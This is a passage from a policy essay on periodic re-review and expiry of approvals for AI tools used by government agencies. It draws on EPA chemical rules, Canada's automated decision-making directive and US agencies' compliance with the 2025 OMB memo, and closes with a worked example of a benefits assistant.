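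Under the 2016 law, states generally can't add new restrictions on a chemical while the EPA evaluates it, but they can if the agency runs late. Bloomberg Government's *Delays in EPA’s Chemical Risk Analyses Invite State Regulations* (2026) reports that a missed deadline had opened more than a dozen chemicals to state regulation by May, although few states had rules for them. A company that prefers one national rule to several state ones therefore has some reason to want the EPA to finish. Congress could similarly let states regulate an AI model whose federal review is overdue.

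### Canada's one-year deadlines

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to software that federal departments use to make, or help make, decisions about people. It covers systems that departments developed or bought after April 1, 2020. Older systems are exempt unless the department significantly modifies them.

Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department has to treat an old system as new if it upgrades the system's analytical capabilities, applies it to a different group of people or uses it for another service. Security patches, moves to a new host and minor retraining don't make a system new. The guide would also cover the benefits assistant, even though caseworkers make every decision, because it lists summaries that help officers determine eligibility as in scope. It exempts "drafting documents" only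 when the work doesn't affect anyone's rights, privileges or interests.

Canada has handled later changes to the directive better than the original exemption. When it tightened the rules on bias testing, explanations and outside review in April 2023, it gave existing systems until April 25, 2024 to comply, according to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023). *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, a guide from Button, a company that builds digital services for governments, lists another deadline of June 24, 2026 for systems that predate June 24, 2025. Directive 3000.09 has no such clause for weapons in service. But Canada's scope guide, which the government last changed in June 2025, still leaves out unmodified systems from before April 2020.

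Between deadlines, the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also requires departments to update their impact assessments and check the system's outcomes "on a scheduled basis", though it doesn't specify how often. They must also obtain and keep every released version of the proprietary software they use, which would let an auditor run an old version beside the current one. This requirement suits older kinds of software better, because a vendor that rents out a model over the internet is unlikely to hand over the weights.

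The directive's main weakness is that each department scores its own system, and the score determines how much scrutiny the system gets. Button also notes that the directive lacks independent enforcement. It does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, one of the country's largest users of automated decisions.

### Comply or stop: the American deadline of April 2026

The United States set a stricter deadline for its own agencies. On April 3, 2025, the White House budget office issued memo M-25-21, the successor to its 2024 memo. Its main requirements applied to "high-impact" AI, which agencies use for actions and decisions with serious consequences for the public. Agencies had 365 days to document that they met these requirements, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. They had to test such AI before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it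 for harm and offer people a way to appeal. If a tool fell short, the agency had to pause or stop using it. Agencies also had to publish any waiver with a justification, according to the National Law Review.

Shortly after the year ended, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had completed the new compliance entries for 90 high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It had retired four others or returned them to development. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. The State Department retired a pilot, although its spokesperson said it had decommissioned nothing.

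Some agencies relabeled their tools instead of changing them. The Energy Department had listed two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as high-impact, but in April it changed the listing to not high-impact, so the requirements for high-impact systems no longer applied. The EPA did the same with a records system. These decisions may have been correct, because an office assistant isn't high-impact if people use it only to tidy up emails. But the right label depends on what every employee does with the tool, and an agency saves a lot of work by choosing the lower label.

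The published inventories also showed gaps at agencies that reported progress. NASA said its single high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its own inventory showed that the monitoring plan was unfinished and no independent review had taken place. The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had neither replied nor posted updated inventories. Homeland Security, which had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, was still using Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents identify people by matching their photographs against a database.

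FedScoop found very few waivers. One, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, excused a document search tool from independent review, even though the Energy Department didn't classify the tool as high-impact.

Later in 2026, officials made it easier to avoid the requirements. In August the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact (FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026)). In October Homeland Security revised its AI directive to let its chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the bans on particular uses (FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026)). The Small Business Administration had reported no high-impact uses in April, and in September its inspector general told it to classify them better (FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*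 (2026)).

The deadline did give Veterans Affairs more reason to document 90 tools and withdraw four, and it made it possible for outsiders to notice the contradiction in NASA's account. But under the memo, agencies classified their own tools, and an agency that ignored the deadline could keep using its tools.

### How much can change between two reviews

A fixed schedule has to match the speed at which the product changes. METR's estimate that time horizons double about every 3.6 months gives a rough idea of that speed for AI. If a system always runs on a model near the frontier, its time horizon grows over t months by a factor of

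2^(t/3.6).

The table also shows a slower trend for comparison.

| Months between reviews | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 | 10 times | 3.3 times |

Frontier horizons therefore grow by a factor of 1.8 to 3.2 between Anthropic's risk reports, which are scheduled every three to six months, and by a factor of about ten between the yearly reviews in the 2024 OMB memo. The review itself also takes time. If reviewers test a model in January and approve it in March for six months, the test results are eight months old when the approval ends, and frontier horizons have grown by a factor of 4.7 since the tests.

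The calculation assumes that the vendor keeps replacing the model. The vendor doesn't have to offer the best one, since a model that is always four months behind improves just as fast. If the agency keeps one version for a year, the whole increase comes on the day it switches, so a review that day is more useful than several during the year. The calculation also assumes that METR's trend continues and holds for medical files as well as software.

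A longer time horizon also does not necessarily mean more risk. Suppose a skilled person needs 20 minutes to summarise a claim file and 20 hours to break into the payments database. The assistant's model has a time horizon of two hours in January and 20 hours the following January. Its summaries have hardly changed, because it could already do that job. It might now succeed at the break-in about half the time, if break-ins resemble the tasks METR used. Even then, the danger depends on whether the assistant can reach the database and whether anyone tries to misuse it. Without that access, the assistant could be safer in the second year because it makes fewer mistakes in its summaries.

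So the growth rate is a reason to check often for dangerous new abilities, but it doesn't give the right interval for every tool. For that, an agency also has to weigh the cost of reviews against the harm they prevent. Let R be the cost of one review, λ the number of serious faults that appear in a month, and h the monthly harm from a fault that nobody has found. With a review every T months, the average fault goes unnoticed for T/2 months. The monthly cost of reviews and faults together is R/T + λhT/2, which is lowest when

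T = √(2R/λh).

Suppose a review costs $40,000, a serious fault appears every 20 months, and an undiscovered fault in the benefits assistant does $100,000 of harm a month. The best interval between reviews is then four months. For a tool that tidies up meeting notes and does only $1,000 of harm a month when it goes wrong, the best interval is 40 months. These figures would be guesses in practice, but the formula takes a square root, so an estimate of harm that is four times too high only halves the interval. The formula also assumes that reviewers find every fault and that somebody fixes it at once, which the history of pesticide labels gives good reason to doubt.

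### When there are too few reviewers

The most obvious objection to scheduled review is that the work piles up. The EPA had fallen behind on old chemicals by 2023, and Bergeson & Campbell's *Pesticides and Chemicals 2025 Annual Report* notes that the agency was still struggling to meet the deadlines for new ones. A regulator that moves staff to old products can delay new ones that might be safer.

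An agency with 50 AI tools would need 200 reviews a year to check each one every three months. If its staff can manage 60, the backlog grows by 140 a year. But suppose five of the tools affect people's income or safety, 15 matter moderately and 30 matter little. Reviewing the top group every three months, the middle group every year and the rest every three years takes 45 reviews a year, which leaves time for 15 more when something unexpected happens.

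This works only if the tools are in the right groups, and the Energy Department's reclassified Copilots show how much can depend on that. Someone outside the office should check a random sample of the lowest group. If five of the 30 tools belong in a higher group, an inspector who examines six at random has about a 70% chance of finding at least one. Offices that know about the inspections also have less reason to choose the convenient label.

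An agency can rerun its stored test files on an AI tool in an afternoon, whereas a study of a pesticide's long-term effects can take years. Staff would then need to spend most of their time on the parts of the review that computers can't repeat, such as finding out how caseworkers now use the tool. Fees could pay for some of this, as they did for pesticides.

### Reviews that approve everything

A busy reviewer can also keep to the schedule by approving whatever arrives. Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that an IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the AI loop "untenable" because of staff cuts. The remark concerned everyday use of AI, but an office that can't spare people to check AI output will also have trouble finding them for a serious renewal review.

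When reviewers approve every renewal, they may be careless, or the tools may be good. The agency can find out which by giving the reviewers a few cases in which it already knows the answer. For example, it could add ten summaries with missing medical findings to the next renewal file. If the reviewers catch nine, their approval is some evidence that the tools work, but if they catch only two, the agency is paying for reviews that miss most of these errors.

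It would also help to do fewer reviews and do them properly. A reviewer with two days for each of 45 tools can talk to users and try to break the system, but one with three hours for each of 200 will mostly read forms. Frequent reviews could then become a formality, which is worse than openly choosing a longer interval, because caseworkers might trust the assistant more after a review that nobody really did.

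### Small vendors and expensive renewals

Scheduled reviews cost small companies a larger share of their sales. If a yearly renewal costs $60,000, a vendor that earns $30 million a year from its product pays 0.2% of that income, while one that earns $300,000 pays 20%. The smaller vendor might withdraw a good product, as some pesticide makers probably did. If enough small vendors left, agencies would depend more on the large ones and find it harder to refuse them renewals later.

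Regulators can reduce this cost by avoiding duplicate tests. Many products use the same underlying model, so its developer could pay for one set of tests on dangerous abilities and share the results with every vendor that builds on it. A small vendor would then test only what it had added. Lower fees and less frequent reviews for low-stakes tools would also help.

A vendor's small size is a poor reason to exempt a high-stakes tool from review, because a claimant who wrongly loses a benefit is harmed just as much by a small vendor's tool. If the vendor can't afford to show that its tool works, and the public still wants the tool, the agency should pay for the review.

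### When nobody can switch it off

The strongest objection to expiry is that officials won't enforce it. The caseworkers' daily quota is based on their having the benefits assistant. If its approval lapses, letters go out late and people with no other income wait longer for money. An official who has to choose between a late review and a queue of angry claimants will extend the approval. Everyone involved expects this, so they don't hurry to finish the review. Congress's extension of the pesticide deadline suggests that this could happen.

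Expiry can still work if stopping is less drastic. The agency could go back to the last approved version, as it would after a bad update. It could also have each team process claims without the assistant one day a quarter, which would keep staff in practice and show how much slower the work is, so that managers could plan for a slowdown of, say, 30%.

A renewal can also be partial. When the EPA reviewed old pesticides, it could ban some uses or require protective clothing or a buffer zone around a treated field. Reviewers could likewise let the assistant keep summarising files but remove its access to payment records. Partial limits are easier to enforce than a complete shutdown, so officials are more likely to impose them.

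The rule should allow extensions, because reviewers are sometimes late through no fault of the agency. One extension of 60 days, with a named official's signature and a published reason, would probably cover most honest cases. Homeland Security's new power to waive any requirement is much less constrained, and an agency that depended heavily on a tool would be tempted to use such a power every time.

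### The benefits assistant under two rules

Suppose the agency replaces its simple novelty trigger with a mix of scheduled and triggered reviews. It keeps an inventory that records each tool's purpose, model, connections, number of users and responsible manager. Because the assistant affects people's income, reviewers examine it every six months. A new model, a new tool, a serious incident or a doubling of users triggers an extra review. Approval expires after a year unless the reviewers renew it. They compare the assistant with the 2024 version as well as the previous one.

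| What happens | Present rule | Mixed design |
|---|---|---|
| A stricter rule arrives in 2026 | The assistant stays exempt | It must meet the new rule at its next renewal |
| Each monthly update adds 0.3 points to the share of incomplete summaries | No review after twenty updates | Reviewers see a rise of 1.8 points after six months |
| The vendor replaces the model without notice | No review | Weekly output tests may show it, or reviewers ask within six months |
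| A manager files it as drafting software | Lighter review | An outside inspector may correct the entry |
| Staff add a button that sends letters | Review only if somebody thinks it matters | Review before anyone uses the button |
| Caseworkers start using it to predict decisions | No review | Reviewers can find out by interviewing them |
| The payments office automates its clerk | No review | Reviewers find out only if they ask that office |

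If each scheduled review costs $30,000, the agency pays $60,000 a year, or $150 for each of its four hundred users, plus the cost of any extra reviews. That seems cheap for reviewing a tool that helps decide whether disabled people get money to live on. With ten users, the cost would be $6,000 each, and the agency might sensibly review the tool less often or drop it.

The mixed design also creates new problems. Staff may stop reporting changes because they assume the next scheduled review will find them. A vendor that knows the dates could hold back a risky update until the week after a review, so reviewers should do some of their testing on unannounced days. Somebody also has to keep the inventory up to date. If the person who wrote it in 2024 has left and nobody has replaced them, reviewers will spend the first morning of each six-monthly review working out what the assistant is now connected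 to.
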